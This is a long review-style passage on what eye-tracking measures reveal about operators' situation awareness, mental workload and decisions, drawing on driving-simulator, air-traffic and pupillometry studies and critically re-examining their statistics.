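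Yiu and colleagues recruited 31 students and staff who had taken an introductory course in air traffic management, and analysed data from 28, excluding three with poor gaze recordings. In each trial, three aircraft moved across a radar screen for five seconds before the picture froze. In the easiest task, participants saw the position of one aircraft and picked its callsign from four options. In the second, they saw a callsign and clicked where that aircraft had been. In the third, they also indicated its heading. Each participant did 25 trials of each task.

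| Task | Share of trials with high situation awareness | Mean pupil diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 93% | 4.07 mm |
| Position | 65% | 4.10 mm |
| Position and heading | 71% | 4.12 mm |

In the two harder tasks, people made more fixations and spent longer fixating in total than in the callsign task, yet they scored lower. Their workload ratings rose with each step in difficulty, but the differences in pupil diameter were not significant. Yiu and colleagues suggest that people may take in less from each fixation under heavy workload, or that they may look at a spot without perceiving what changes there.

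A simpler possibility is that the scores differed because the tests did. The callsign test was easier to pass, because a pure guess is right one time in four, whereas a click in the position task counted as high awareness only if it landed within about 64 pixels of the aircraft. Harder tasks can also cause both more looking and lower scores. Within each task, the people who fixated more might still have known more, which a comparison between tasks cannot show. Still, the experiment shows that more fixations do not always mean more awareness, and software that assumed they did would have been wrong here.

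### Where drivers looked before they crashed

The same problem appears in driving, where a wide spread of gaze can accompany good awareness or none. In *Are you in the loop?*, Louw and Merat (2017) had 60 drivers supervise Level 2 automation in a University of Leeds simulator. To take some of them "out of the loop", they covered the road scene with light fog, opaque fog, or opaque fog plus a visual task, while a fourth group kept a clear view. Drivers' horizontal gaze was generally more spread out under automation than when they steered themselves, and drivers looked around more in opaque fog. Those drivers could not see the traffic, so their wide scanning cannot have reflected awareness of it. After the fog lifted and an alert drew attention to a possible incident ahead, gaze was similar in all four groups.

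Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017), in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, used a similar design with 75 drivers, adding a fifth group that had a clear view but repeated digits aloud. They also examined crashes. The automated drive included six encounters with a car in front. In two of them, that car braked hard, leaving three seconds before a collision unless the driver stepped in. Nineteen drivers crashed the first time it braked and four the second.

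The researchers measured the share of fixations that fell within a 6° circle at the centre of the road, second by second from the alert onward. The car in front braked three seconds after the alert.

| Second after the alert | Drivers who crashed | Drivers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51% (over the first two seconds) | 70.5% |
| Second | | 84% |
| Third | 97% | 71.3% |

The drivers who crashed into the car ahead at first looked at the danger zone less than the drivers who avoided a crash. They then looked at it almost exclusively, including in the fourth and fifth seconds, while the car ahead was braking. A camera-based check for eyes on the road at the moment of braking would have rated them the more attentive group.

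Louw and colleagues suggest that the car's behaviour surprised and overloaded these drivers, or that they trusted the automation to deal with it. Gaze data can't show which explanation is right. The pattern also needs replicating, since it rests on 19 people and on separate comparisons for each of six seconds, and the two groups did not differ when the researchers averaged over all six. Even so, it favours measuring gaze second by second, because an average over the whole approach would have hidden the difference.

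Louw and Merat conclude that situations which draw gaze to the road centre are likely to improve situation awareness, whereas the review of driving studies that Moens and colleagues examined linked awareness to widely spread gaze. These findings are compatible if awareness depends on looking where the important information is. The hazard in the Leeds experiments was directly ahead, but a driver about to change lane needs information from the mirrors.

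The order in which people look at things carries information that totals leave out. In *Using Markov Chains to Understand the Sequence of Drivers' Gaze Transitions*, Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues had 29 drivers in the Leeds simulator overtake a slower vehicle 12 times in each of three drives. In one they drove manually, in another they took over from the automation for each lane change, and in the third the car changed lane by itself. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that drivers looked away from the road centre at similar times in all three. Gonçalves and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of gaze moving from one area to another, which are also used to calculate transition entropy.

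When drivers had to take over, they shifted their gaze between the road and the side mirrors less often than in manual driving, and were more likely to check the display showing the automation's status. When the car changed lane by itself, they looked back to the road centre less often after looking elsewhere. A driver who checks the dashboard before pulling out may look away from the road for as long as one who checks the mirror, but will miss a lorry visible only in the mirror.

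### Predicting awareness from many measures at once

A combination of gaze measures might have a fixed meaning even if no single measure does. The most developed attempt to combine them is the model by Zhou and colleagues, who used recordings of 32 people, 29 of them men and most of them engineering students, watching 33 simulated traffic videos. Each video lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed a three-lane road with five or six other vehicles, seen from the driver's seat of an automated car. In 16 of the videos a vehicle braked hard and the viewer had to choose how to respond. Afterwards, viewers rebuilt the scene by placing the vehicles where they remembered them and marking each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car.

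The rebuilt scene supplied the awareness score that the model had to predict. Zhou and colleagues measured three errors: in the number of vehicles, in their distance and in their speed. They turned each into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect) and took the average:

awareness score = (number score + distance score + speed score) / 3

A viewer with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have an awareness score of 0.7. Like SAGAT, this method tests awareness directly and depends on memory.

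The model's inputs were 16 eye measures for each viewing of a video. Four described saccades (their number and the mean, variation and maximum of their length), and four described fixations (their number and the mean, variation and maximum of their duration). Five were counts of fixations on the rear-view mirror, the left mirror, the right mirror, the road and the sky. The last three described the pupil. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with 12 more inputs, such as the length of the video and the viewer's driving experience, but not all of these would be available in a car.

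The model consists of decision trees. A tree sorts viewings by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the viewer fixated the rear-view mirror more than five times, and assigns a number to each resulting group. In gradient boosting, the software builds a first tree, calculates how far off its predictions are, builds a second tree to correct part of the remaining error, and continues in that way. The prediction for a viewing with eye measures x is the sum of all the trees:

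prediction = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_J(x)

Zhou and colleagues used SHAP values to find out what the model relied on. These values split each prediction into a baseline plus a contribution from every input. For one 20-second viewing, the baseline was 0.711. Seven fixations on the rear-view mirror raised the prediction by about 0.04, 26 fixations on the road lowered it by about 0.02, and other inputs brought it to 0.727. The viewer's actual score was 0.747.

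Across all viewings, the number of fixations on the rear-view mirror was the most important eye measure. The predicted score rose with more of these fixations but levelled off after about 11. Many fixations on the road lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a viewer who keeps looking ahead has less time for the mirrors, and rebuilding the whole scene requires knowing what is behind. Longer fixations also went with higher predicted scores.

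These findings are about the model, so applying them to drivers requires care. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.753 for mirror fixations, but it is between the number of fixations and their contribution within the model, not the viewer's score. Fixation counts also depend on the length of the video. A viewer can't fixate a mirror seven times in a one-second clip, and viewers of one-second clips scored worst, so some of the apparent benefit of mirror fixations may come from having more time. Clip length can't explain the result for the road, because longer clips also allow more road fixations, and those lowered the prediction.

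### Checking the headline figure

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.719 between the predicted and actual scores, using eye measures alone. Linear regression, which just adds up the weighted inputs, reached 0.361 on the same data. That looks like a doubling, but the size of the errors gives a different picture. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), a kind of typical miss, is

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

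where yᵢ is the actual score, ŷᵢ is the predicted one and N is the number of viewings, here 32 × 33 = 1,056. It fell only from 0.126 with linear regression to 0.121 with the boosted trees.

The two figures should move together. If a model's predictions have the right average and a sensible spread,

RMSE ≈ σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the actual scores and r is the correlation. Linear regression's figures give σ = 0.126 / √(1 − 0.361²), or about 0.135. That is also the error of someone who ignores the eyes and guesses the average score every time. Working backwards from each model's error gives the correlation that one would expect.

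| Model, eye measures only | RMSE | Reported r | r expected from the RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | about 0.135 | none | 0 |
| Linear regression | 0.126 | 0.361 | 0.36 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.123 | 0.412 | 0.41 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.127 | 0.691 | 0.34 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, the chosen model) | 0.121 | 0.719 | about 0.45 |

The reported and expected values agree for linear regression, as they must by construction, and for the random forest, where agreement wasn't guaranteed. They disagree for both kinds of boosted tree. XGBoost is the oddest, with a larger error than linear regression but nearly twice the correlation. Linear regression can also be compared with the chosen model without a formula. When Zhou and colleagues gave linear regression all 28 inputs, its error was 0.121, the same as the chosen model's, and its correlation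 was 0.447.

The correlation of 0.719 and the error of 0.121 more likely came from different calculations than from the same one. A single set of predictions could produce both figures only if it were off-centre or spread far too widely or narrowly, and training penalises those faults. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the boosted trees in Python and the other models in Matlab, and the mismatch follows that division. If the Python correlation included viewings that the model had trained on, it would be too high, but the paper does not make clear whether it did. The error is the safer figure, and by that measure the eye data improve on guessing the average by about 10 per cent.

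The validation method raises a second concern about how the model would do with a new driver. Zhou and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the viewings into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth and repeats until every part has served as the test. They do not mention keeping all of one person's viewings in the same part. If the division was random, nearly every viewer contributed to both training and testing. The model could then learn to recognise a person by, say, a characteristic pupil size, and predict that person's usual score without learning anything general about gaze and awareness. Mean pupil diameter was the second most important eye measure, although Zhou and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between it and awareness. The same problem applies to the videos, since each appeared 32 times. A stricter test would use only people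 and videos that were not in the training data.

The label "real time" also needs qualifying. The software makes a prediction in less than a millisecond, but each one summarises a whole clip. The viewers also knew they would have to rebuild the scene.

Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, moved closer to real use. Their participants sat in a desktop driving simulator and played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself, and takeover requests interrupted the game. Of 67 people, 44 supplied usable data. The model combined eye measures with heart rate, skin conductance and driver characteristics, all averaged over 30-second windows. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with measured situation awareness and an RMSE of 0.89.

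The awareness score was the driver's own rating, from 0 to 3, every 30 seconds. If the error is in points on that scale, a typical miss was nearly a third of the whole range, and the formula above again gives a strangely high standard deviation for the ratings, about 1.4. The maximum possible is 1.5, with half the ratings at 0 and half at 3. A self-rating is also a weaker reference measure than a rebuilt scene. And since the drivers were alternating between Tetris and the road, a model could do well by detecting which of the two they were attending to, which a much simpler program could do from gaze direction.

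### Looking without seeing

The oldest objection to all these measures is that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. The Leeds drivers who stared at a braking car and hit it may have failed to notice it, or they may have noticed it and reacted too late. Yiu and colleagues also raise the possibility that people could look at something on their radar screens without noticing it.

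People can also notice things without looking at them. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, notes that eye tracking mainly reveals overt attention, which involves moving the eyes, and can miss covert attention, which does not. Gaze also may not show what a driver learns by hearing, such as from a siren or, as in Petersen and colleagues' study, from a car that tells her about the traffic.

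Drivers can look at something without noticing it, so gaze is better at detecting that a driver has missed something than at confirming that she is aware of it. In an example with invented numbers, a lorry is visible only in the mirror and half of all drivers know about it. Among those who know, 95 per cent have looked in the mirror since it appeared, and the rest heard it. Among those who don't know, 40 per cent have looked without noticing it. The probability that a driver knows about the lorry is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70 per cent, if the camera records a look, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 8 per cent, if it doesn't.

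That asymmetry holds only for event-linked measures. These require the car's sensors to detect the lorry and record when it came into view, and the eye tracker must be accurate enough to distinguish glances at the mirror from glances at the windscreen. A low total of mirror fixations over the past minute does not support the same conclusion, because there may have been nothing behind the car to see.

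Researchers disagree about whether gaze can measure anything beyond perception, the first of Endsley's levels. Moens and colleagues think it can't. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* is more optimistic, and associates the first level with whether and how soon people fixate an object, and the second, comprehension, with the order in which they look at things. The order may well reflect comprehension. A driver who looks from a lorry to the end of her lane and back may be working out whether there is room, but she could make the same eye movements if she were confused.

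None of these experiments tests projection, the third level of situation awareness. In the dial task, participants judged whether a pointer had crossed a line. Zhou and colleagues asked where vehicles were and how their speeds compared with the viewer's own, and Yiu and colleagues class even their heading task as perception. An experiment could test projection by stopping a driving simulation, asking drivers where a lorry approaching from behind will be in five seconds, and comparing their answers with the timing of their earlier looks. One brief look in the mirror gives the lorry's position, but judging how fast it is gaining takes a longer look or a second one. Drivers who looked only once and briefly should therefore know that the lorry is there but misjudge when it will reach them.

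## What the eyes show about workload

Researchers have to infer situation awareness from where a person looks. For workload they have more signals, because mental effort also affects the pupils and eyelids, which people barely control. Many other things affect them too, and the most troublesome in a car is daylight.

### The pupil and mental effort

Pupils widen during mental effort, and anyone can see this in a mirror. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* quotes an exercise in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told his readers to watch their own pupils while multiplying 81 by 17 in their heads. In 1964, Eckhard Hess and James Polt found that people's pupils widened while they worked on a multiplication, widened more for harder ones, and shrank back once they had given the answer. In 1966, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty read out strings of digits for people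 to repeat. The pupil widened a little with each digit heard and narrowed with each digit spoken, and longer strings produced larger peaks. Psychologists call this widening in step with a task the task-evoked pupil response, and it seldom exceeds half a millimetre.

Mathôt (2018) explains in *Pupillometry* that a ring-shaped muscle narrows the pupil and a radial muscle widens it. Effort and arousal raise activity in the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. This activity makes the radial muscle contract and inhibits the nerve cells that make the ring muscle contract. Mathôt thinks that anything that activates the mind widens the pupil, and that attempts to tie the response to one mental process are bound to fail. Emotion also widens the pupil, so a driver's pupils may widen because she is working out whether to change lane or because a lorry has just frightened her.

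The pupil response can also reverse when a task is too hard. *Optimizing the usage of pupillary based indicators for cognitive workload* (Fehringer, 2021) describes an experiment in which Zekveld and Kramer had 37 people listen to masked speech. Listeners of lower ability reported giving up more often when the speech was hardest to understand, and their pupils widened less than they did for moderately difficult speech. An overloaded driver who has stopped trying may therefore have pupils the same size as those of a driver with little to do. Sometimes there is no clear response, as in Yiu and colleagues' radar tasks.

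### Light

According to Mathôt, the pupil's diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres, enough to change the light entering the eye by a factor of 16. The half-millimetre change caused by mental effort is small by comparison. The pupil starts to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on and reaches its minimum after about 1.5 seconds, but it can take many seconds to widen again in the dark. It also narrows when the eyes focus on something close, so a driver's pupils will shrink when she looks from the road to a novel, whatever her workload.

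The simplest correction is to measure pupil size as a change from a baseline. Luo, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Workload Estimation Using Eye Tracking*, recorded each person's pupils for two 30-second periods while they relaxed and looked at a white wall. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) instead used the first 90 samples of the recording as the baseline and added up the dilation above it. Baselines correct for differences between people but not for changes in light. If a driver's baseline is 5.0 millimetres in the shade and her pupils shrink to 3.5 in the sun, the change is −30 per cent however hard she is working.

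A second method is to predict the pupil's response to light and subtract it. The researcher measures how a person's pupil responds to different brightnesses, uses this to estimate the diameter that the current light should produce, and attributes the remainder to effort. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* also allowed for differences in how quickly people's pupils respond. *A Recurrent Neural Network for Attenuating Non-cognitive Components of Pupil Dynamics* trains a network to remove the light response. All these methods require knowing how much light reaches the eye, which in a car changes with the weather, the road and where the driver looks.

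Subtraction also assumes that effort adds the same amount at every brightness. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of emotional arousal on pupil size depend on luminance*, report that it does not. In their earlier work, effort and light interacted multiplicatively, so a better model would be

diameter = f(L) + g(L) × effort

where L is the luminance (the brightness of what the person sees), f is the ordinary light response and g is the strength of the effort response at that luminance. Effort had its strongest effect below 37 candelas per square metre. A sunlit road is many times brighter than that, so g is probably small in daytime driving, and even a perfect estimate of f would leave little signal to recover. Matching brightness may not be sufficient in the laboratory either. Parrella, Gurung and Grubb (2025), in *Luminance Matching in Cognitive Pupillometry Is Not Enough*,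 make that case using the orientation of what people are shown.

### Counting rapid changes

Another family of methods measures how the pupil's size fluctuates rather than the size itself. The oldest is the Index of Cognitive Activity (ICA), which Sandra Marshall patented. Its premise, as *The Frequency of Rapid Pupil Dilations* explains, is that light causes large, slow changes and thought causes small, fast ones. The software therefore splits the recording into slow and fast components with a wavelet transform, which compares the signal with short wave shapes of different lengths. It then discards the slow components, removes noise and counts the remaining rapid dilations.

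The patent keeps some details of the ICA out of researchers' hands, so Andrew Duchowski and colleagues published an open version, the Index of Pupillary Activity (IPA). It works as follows:

1. Remove the data around each blink, using a 200-millisecond window.
2. Apply the wavelet transform twice and keep one of the resulting levels of detail.
3. Find the local peaks in the size of the wavelet coefficients, the numbers that say how strongly the signal matches each wave.
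4. Discard peaks below a threshold, σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the estimated noise and n is the number of coefficients.
5. Divide the number of remaining peaks by the length of the recording.

A recording with 30 remaining peaks in 60 seconds has an IPA of 0.5 per second. The later Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity (LHIPA) divides a low-frequency component by a higher-frequency one and counts the peaks in that ratio. Unlike the IPA, the LHIPA falls as workload rises.

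Recent tests of these indices have been discouraging. Fehringer gave 55 students spatial puzzles at six levels of difficulty, and their accuracy fell from 95 per cent at the easiest level to 43 per cent at the hardest. The average ICA and IPA of the two eyes rose between staring at crosses and solving the easiest puzzles, but did not reliably separate any level from the next. When the students stared at crosses again after the test, their ICA was about as high as during the easiest puzzles. The difference between the two eyes' values did better, separating puzzles with one rotated element from those with two.

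Schierhorst, Rick and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of two pupillometric measures as indicators of cognitive strain*, found that neither the ICA nor the IPA distinguished increasing levels of strain in mental arithmetic, and that both changed with the brightness of the computer screen. Researchers still use these indices as though light did not affect them. *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, for instance, used LHIPA because it is supposedly unaffected by luminance.

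Part of the trouble may be the premise that the pupil responds slowly to light. It finishes narrowing within about 1.5 seconds of a light coming on. A car travelling at 100 km/h past trees 14 metres apart passes about two of them a second, so sunlight between the trunks flickers at about 2 hertz. That is within the 1.6 to 4 hertz band that Peysakhovich and colleagues used in an experiment on memory load. Reviewers disagree about whether light affected the frequency bands in that experiment. Jayawardena, Jayawardana and Gwizdka (2025), in *Measuring Mental Effort in Real Time Using Pupillometry*, write that ambient light left them largely unaffected, whereas *Pupillary Hippus as a Biomarker* reports that luminance affected both bands.

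Jayawardena and colleagues also tried to make a frequency index work live. Their earlier version, RIPA, used filters that cut off at 82.5 and 340.5 hertz when the tracker took 1,000 samples a second, although changes in the pupil related to thought occur below about 4 hertz. The new version, RIPA2, estimates how fast the pupil is changing with two filters, one that passes changes up to about 4 hertz and one that passes only those below about 0.29, and computes

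RIPA2 = (rate of change from the faster filter)² − (rate of change from the slower filter)²

Researchers tested RIPA2 on the n-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each matches the one n places earlier. Data from 28 people showed a small effect of difficulty on RIPA2 (η² = 0.029), a smaller one on LHIPA (0.018) and no reliable effect on the old RIPA. The RIPA2 score was lowest at n = 0, highest at n = 2 and slightly lower at n = 3, perhaps because people disengaged. The largest difference between levels was 0.42 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a session at n = 2 would score above one at n = 0 only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers analysed only sessions with more than 80 per cent accuracy, which excluded the people most likely to be overloaded.

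RIPA2 also lags slightly. Its slower filter needs 3.2 seconds of data and describes the middle of that window, so each value reflects the pupil 1.6 seconds earlier. Averaging the output over a second or two adds to the delay. The lag is short enough for use in a car, but the weak signal is a bigger obstacle.

### Blinks, fixations and saccades

A blink interrupts vision, so people suppress blinks when they need to keep looking. Luo and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Recarte and colleagues that separated visual demand from mental demand. Blinks became shorter when either demand rose, but the blink rate fell when people searched for something visually and rose when they listened, talked or calculated. A rising blink rate may therefore mean more mental work, less visual work or both. Blink duration is the safer measure, and Benedetto and colleagues found it more sensitive and reliable than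 blink rate in a 2011 simulated driving experiment.

For fixations the usual claim is that people need longer to take in difficult information, so mean fixation duration rises with workload. Luo and colleagues cite several studies for this, and they also list studies in which people fixate more often under load. Both can't rise very far together, because

fixations per minute × mean fixation duration ≤ 60 seconds

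and fixations already take up most of a person's time. Whether fixations become longer or more frequent probably depends on the task. Decoding one dense display takes longer looks, while searching many displays against the clock takes more and shorter ones. In a review of 26 studies of drone operators, Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani (2024), in *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators*, describe one in which the average fixation became shorter as workload rose. They found no consensus on which eye measures to use.

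Saccades are similarly ambiguous. Some researchers have found more of them under load, according to *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020). Others have found that they get smaller, which fits the idea that people explore less when they are mentally busy. Recarte and Nunes found smaller saccades when they gave drivers verbal and spatial imagery tasks on real roads.

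A person's strategy also affects all these measures. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) had 48 people do four flight-like tasks at once. They told participants to put one task first in simulated storms and to treat all four equally in good weather. They also varied whether automation handled the main task reliably. The instructions and the automation's reliability each affected workload and various eye measures. The instructions came with a score based on how often participants' gaze switched between tasks, so the experiment rewarded some of the eye movements it measured. Even so, a change in scanning may come from a change in priorities.

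### Looking away and staring ahead

The most widely used gaze measure of drivers' workload is percent road centre, the share of gaze that falls within an area around the driver's most frequent gaze direction. Victor, Harbluk and Engström (2005) found in *Sensitivity of eye-movement measures to in-vehicle task difficulty* that this measure and the spread of gaze were more sensitive and reliable than older measures. Their drawback is that visual and cognitive load change each measure in opposite directions.

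Tasks that require looking, such as reading a message, create visual load and draw drivers' gaze off the road. Tasks that require only thought, such as a difficult phone call, create cognitive load and tend to keep drivers' gaze on the road centre, so they look less at the mirrors and side roads.

| Measure | Visual load | Cognitive load |
|---|---|---|
| Percent road centre | falls | usually rises |
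| Spread of gaze | usually widens | usually narrows |
| Blink rate | falls | rises |
| Blink duration | falls | falls |

Averaging gaze over time can hide distraction. For example, a driver might normally look at the road centre 75 per cent of the time. In one minute, she reads a message for 20 seconds, looking at the road centre for 45 per cent of that time, and then argues on a hands-free call for 40 seconds, looking there for 90 per cent of it. With these invented figures, she looks at the road centre for 9 + 36 = 45 seconds out of 60, which is her usual 75 per cent, even though she was distracted for the whole minute.

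Nilsson, Victor and colleagues examined how the narrowing happens. They had people do an n-back task while driving through an intersection and past a hidden exit in a simulator. The task made drivers skip some glances to the side but did not change the timing of the remaining ones. Skipping a glance is more dangerous than delaying it, because a driver who checks the exit late may still see a car coming out.

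In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) had 29 people drive a simulator with and without spoken sums such as 83 + 42. Over whole motorway stretches, the sums lowered percent road centre from 76.1 to 73.3, the opposite of the usual effect. The researchers suspected that adding made people look up, so they separated the roughly seven seconds of each sum from the intervals between sums. The horizontal spread of gaze averaged about 7.0° during the sums and 8.3° between them. In those intervals, drivers looked around more than they did on drives without any sums, and Halin and colleagues suggest they were catching up on the traffic. A monitor that averaged over five minutes would have missed the narrowing of gaze during the sums.

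Adaptive cruise control, which holds the car's speed and distance, had at least as large an effect as the sums. Percent road centre was 75.8 with it on and 71.9 with it off. But drivers chose when to switch it on, so the road may also have differed. Louw and Merat found instead that gaze spread out under Level 2 automation. Halin and colleagues think the results differ because their own drivers still had to steer.

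Fixed alarm thresholds therefore transfer poorly between settings. Victor developed a detector that treated a percent road centre above 92 as a sign of gaze concentration, yet drivers in a different simulator study averaged over 90 with no extra task. When a Level 3 car is driving itself, a person reading a novel has no reason to watch the road centre, so a hard passage is unlikely to make her look there more.

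### Luo and colleagues' estimator

Each measure can fail in its own way, so a sensible estimator combines several. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on 24 students who drove a simulated military vehicle remotely at 15 metres per second, sharing the steering with software. The software aimed for a line one metre off centre, to imitate a fault in its perception. While driving, the students checked sets of four images on a second screen and pressed a paddle to report whether any contained a threat. The researchers varied workload by changing the time limit for each set, counting 1.5 seconds as high workload and 6.5 seconds as moderate. Participants in a pilot study rated the shorter limit as harder on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

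Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the software analysed 4-second stretches of the recording. It fed four descriptions of the eyes to four separate models:

- the change in pupil size from the white-wall baseline
- the path of the gaze across the screens
- summary figures for fixations and saccades, such as the number of fixations and the mean size of the saccades
- the position and duration of each fixation

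A Bayesian formula then combined the four:

P(w | x₁, …, x₄) ∝ P(w) × ∏ᵢ [ Σₘ P(mᵢ = m | w) × P(xᵢ | mᵢ = m) ]

Here w is the true workload level, xᵢ is the i-th description of the eyes and mᵢ is the level that model i assigns. The term P(mᵢ = m | w) records how often each model was right or wrong in earlier tests, so an unreliable model has less influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that high and moderate workload are equally likely beforehand. The pupil model is right 80 per cent of the time and gives the data a likelihood of 0.9 under high workload and 0.1 under moderate. Its support for high workload is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, against 0.26 for moderate. The gaze-path model is right 65 per cent of the time and gives likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.7, so its support is 0.44 for high and 0.56 for moderate. Multiplying the two models' support gives 0.326 for high and 0.146 for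 moderate, so the probability of high workload is 69 per cent.

The formula assumes the models' errors are independent once the workload is known. That is doubtful because three of the four inputs describe the same eye movements, and counting the same evidence more than once makes the estimate overconfident.

The estimator combines evidence across the four models but not over time, because it treats each 4-second window separately. A sudden rise in workload therefore takes up to four seconds to fill the window, plus computing time. Luo and colleagues suggest linking successive windows. If two in a row each gave a 69 per cent probability of the same workload level, and their errors were independent and the workload constant, the odds would rise from 2.2 to 5 and the probability to 83 per cent. *Model-Based Estimation of Mental Workload in Drivers Using Pupil Size Measurements* (2023) carries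 information forward with a Kalman filter, which predicts the current workload from the last estimate and corrects the prediction with each new pupil measurement.

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "high" labels that are correct with the share of truly high stretches that the model finds. Random guessing between two equally common levels would score about 0.5.

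| Input | F1, people not in the training data |
|---|---|
| All four combined | 0.823 |
| Pupil change | 0.772 |
| Fixation and saccade summary | 0.745 |
| Position and duration of fixations | 0.674 |
| Gaze path | 0.653 |

The pupil score may not reflect effort alone. A white screen appeared for one second between image sets. If each set stayed up for its full time limit, the white screen took up 40 per cent of the time under high workload (1 second in 2.5) and 13 per cent under moderate workload (1 in 7.5). A model could learn to recognise the pupil's response to these flashes, and the gaze models could learn the faster rhythm of the images. Making the screen between sets as bright as the images would help to show whether the pupil score reflects effort or light.

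### New people and new tasks

Luo and colleagues trained their models on 18 people and tested them on the other six, repeating this 50 times with different groups. When they instead trained the estimator on each person's own earlier drives, the average F1 rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. A car could therefore use a general model on a new driver with little loss of accuracy, at least if the driver resembled these students and did the same task. The personal models' F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across participants. For one person, an estimator using only pupil data scored 0.59, little better than guessing, while the combined estimator scored 0.78.

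Most earlier work is less reassuring. Luo and colleagues list nine previous estimators, six of them tested only on people whose data was also used in training. *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022) describes a person-independent workload classifier for driving in a virtual-reality headset, where the experimenter controls the light. But the researchers used pupil diameter both to help label the data as high or low load and as an input to the classifier, so the test was partly circular. Of the 90 studies in *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States*, 65 took place at computer screens, 12 in simulators and only 7 in everyday settings. *Eye-Based Construct Measurement and Its Validity* (2025), which covers 127 studies and uses drivers' cognitive load as its worked example, concludes that research on validation remains limited.

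Generalising to a new person is also easier than generalising to a new kind of workload. Luo and colleagues varied only the time limit, and they say they don't know whether their estimator would recognise workload from traffic, weather or bends in the road.

In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) estimated workload, trust and perceived risk for 20 people in simulated Level 3 driving without eye tracking. The inputs were whether the car was passing roadworks, whether the driver was using the automation, and drivers' occasional ratings when the car stopped at junctions. The estimator gives a range of possible values for each state, and for most participants it achieved at least 75 per cent consistency in testing. Wider ranges are easier to get right, so that figure means little without their width. Each driver also had a separate model,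 which requires data from that driver before it can be used.

### Low workload, underload and drowsiness

An estimator that distinguishes high from moderate workload may still misclassify underload, the state that automated cars are most likely to produce, in which workload is so low that the person disengages. Low workload means only that a task leaves spare capacity, and the person may be wide awake. Drowsiness is reduced wakefulness, which can occur even in heavy traffic.

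Pupil size doesn't reliably distinguish fatigue from low workload. Fatigue makes the pupil smaller, as Fehringer notes, and so does an easy task, although renewed engagement can widen it again despite the fatigue. Eyelids are more useful because mental work shortens blinks, while drowsiness makes the lids close slowly and stay closed longer. The standard measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 80 per cent closed. Russo and colleagues describe a study in which another measure, the irregularity of the pupil's position over time, indicated fatigue more consistently than PERCLOS did. Tired people's eye movements became more regular, probably because their fixations lengthened and their saccades slowed. In a separate study, of long drone flights, the operators' blink rate and a drop in their number of fixations indicated disengagement.

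In an automated car, eyelid position can be misleading without context. Someone reading a novel in her lap lowers her lids to look down, which a camera system may misclassify as sleepiness. If she is absorbed in the book, she needs a warning early enough to finish her sentence and look around, but if she is falling asleep, she needs to be woken first. A system that detects only that her workload is low can't determine which warning to give.

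## What gaze shows about decisions, including decisions made with AI advice

Researchers who infer situation awareness or workload from gaze need a test or a questionnaire to check the result. Decisions are easier to study, because the researcher can see what the person chose and when. Eye tracking also shows which information the person looked at before choosing, in what order, and how often they went back and forth between the options.

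Looking back and forth between options is a sign of doubt. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 60 pairs of AI-generated images each and asked them to choose one from each pair and rate their confidence. People switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The average decision took 11 seconds, so the difference amounts to less than one extra switch per decision. Using the number of switches to identify high-confidence decisions was 66 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for calling every decision uncertain.

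### The drift towards the chosen option

Just before people choose between two things, their gaze shifts towards the one they are about to pick. *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (Shimojo, Simion and colleagues, 2003) is the classic demonstration. Five people looked at 19 pairs of faces, matched for attractiveness, and pressed a key to choose the more attractive face in each. The researchers aligned the recordings at the key press and calculated how often, at each moment before it, gaze was on the face that the person went on to choose. This figure rose from about 50 per cent early on to 83 per cent at the key press. The rise was weaker when other groups chose the rounder face or the less attractive one.

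Shimojo and colleagues called this the gaze cascade and proposed a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like and come to like what they look at. To test whether looking increases liking, they controlled where people looked. Two faces appeared in turn on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300, so viewers had to move their eyes to follow them. After six rounds, viewers preferred the longer-shown face 59 per cent of the time. When both faces appeared in the centre, so that the eyes stayed still, the figure was 46 per cent, no better than chance.

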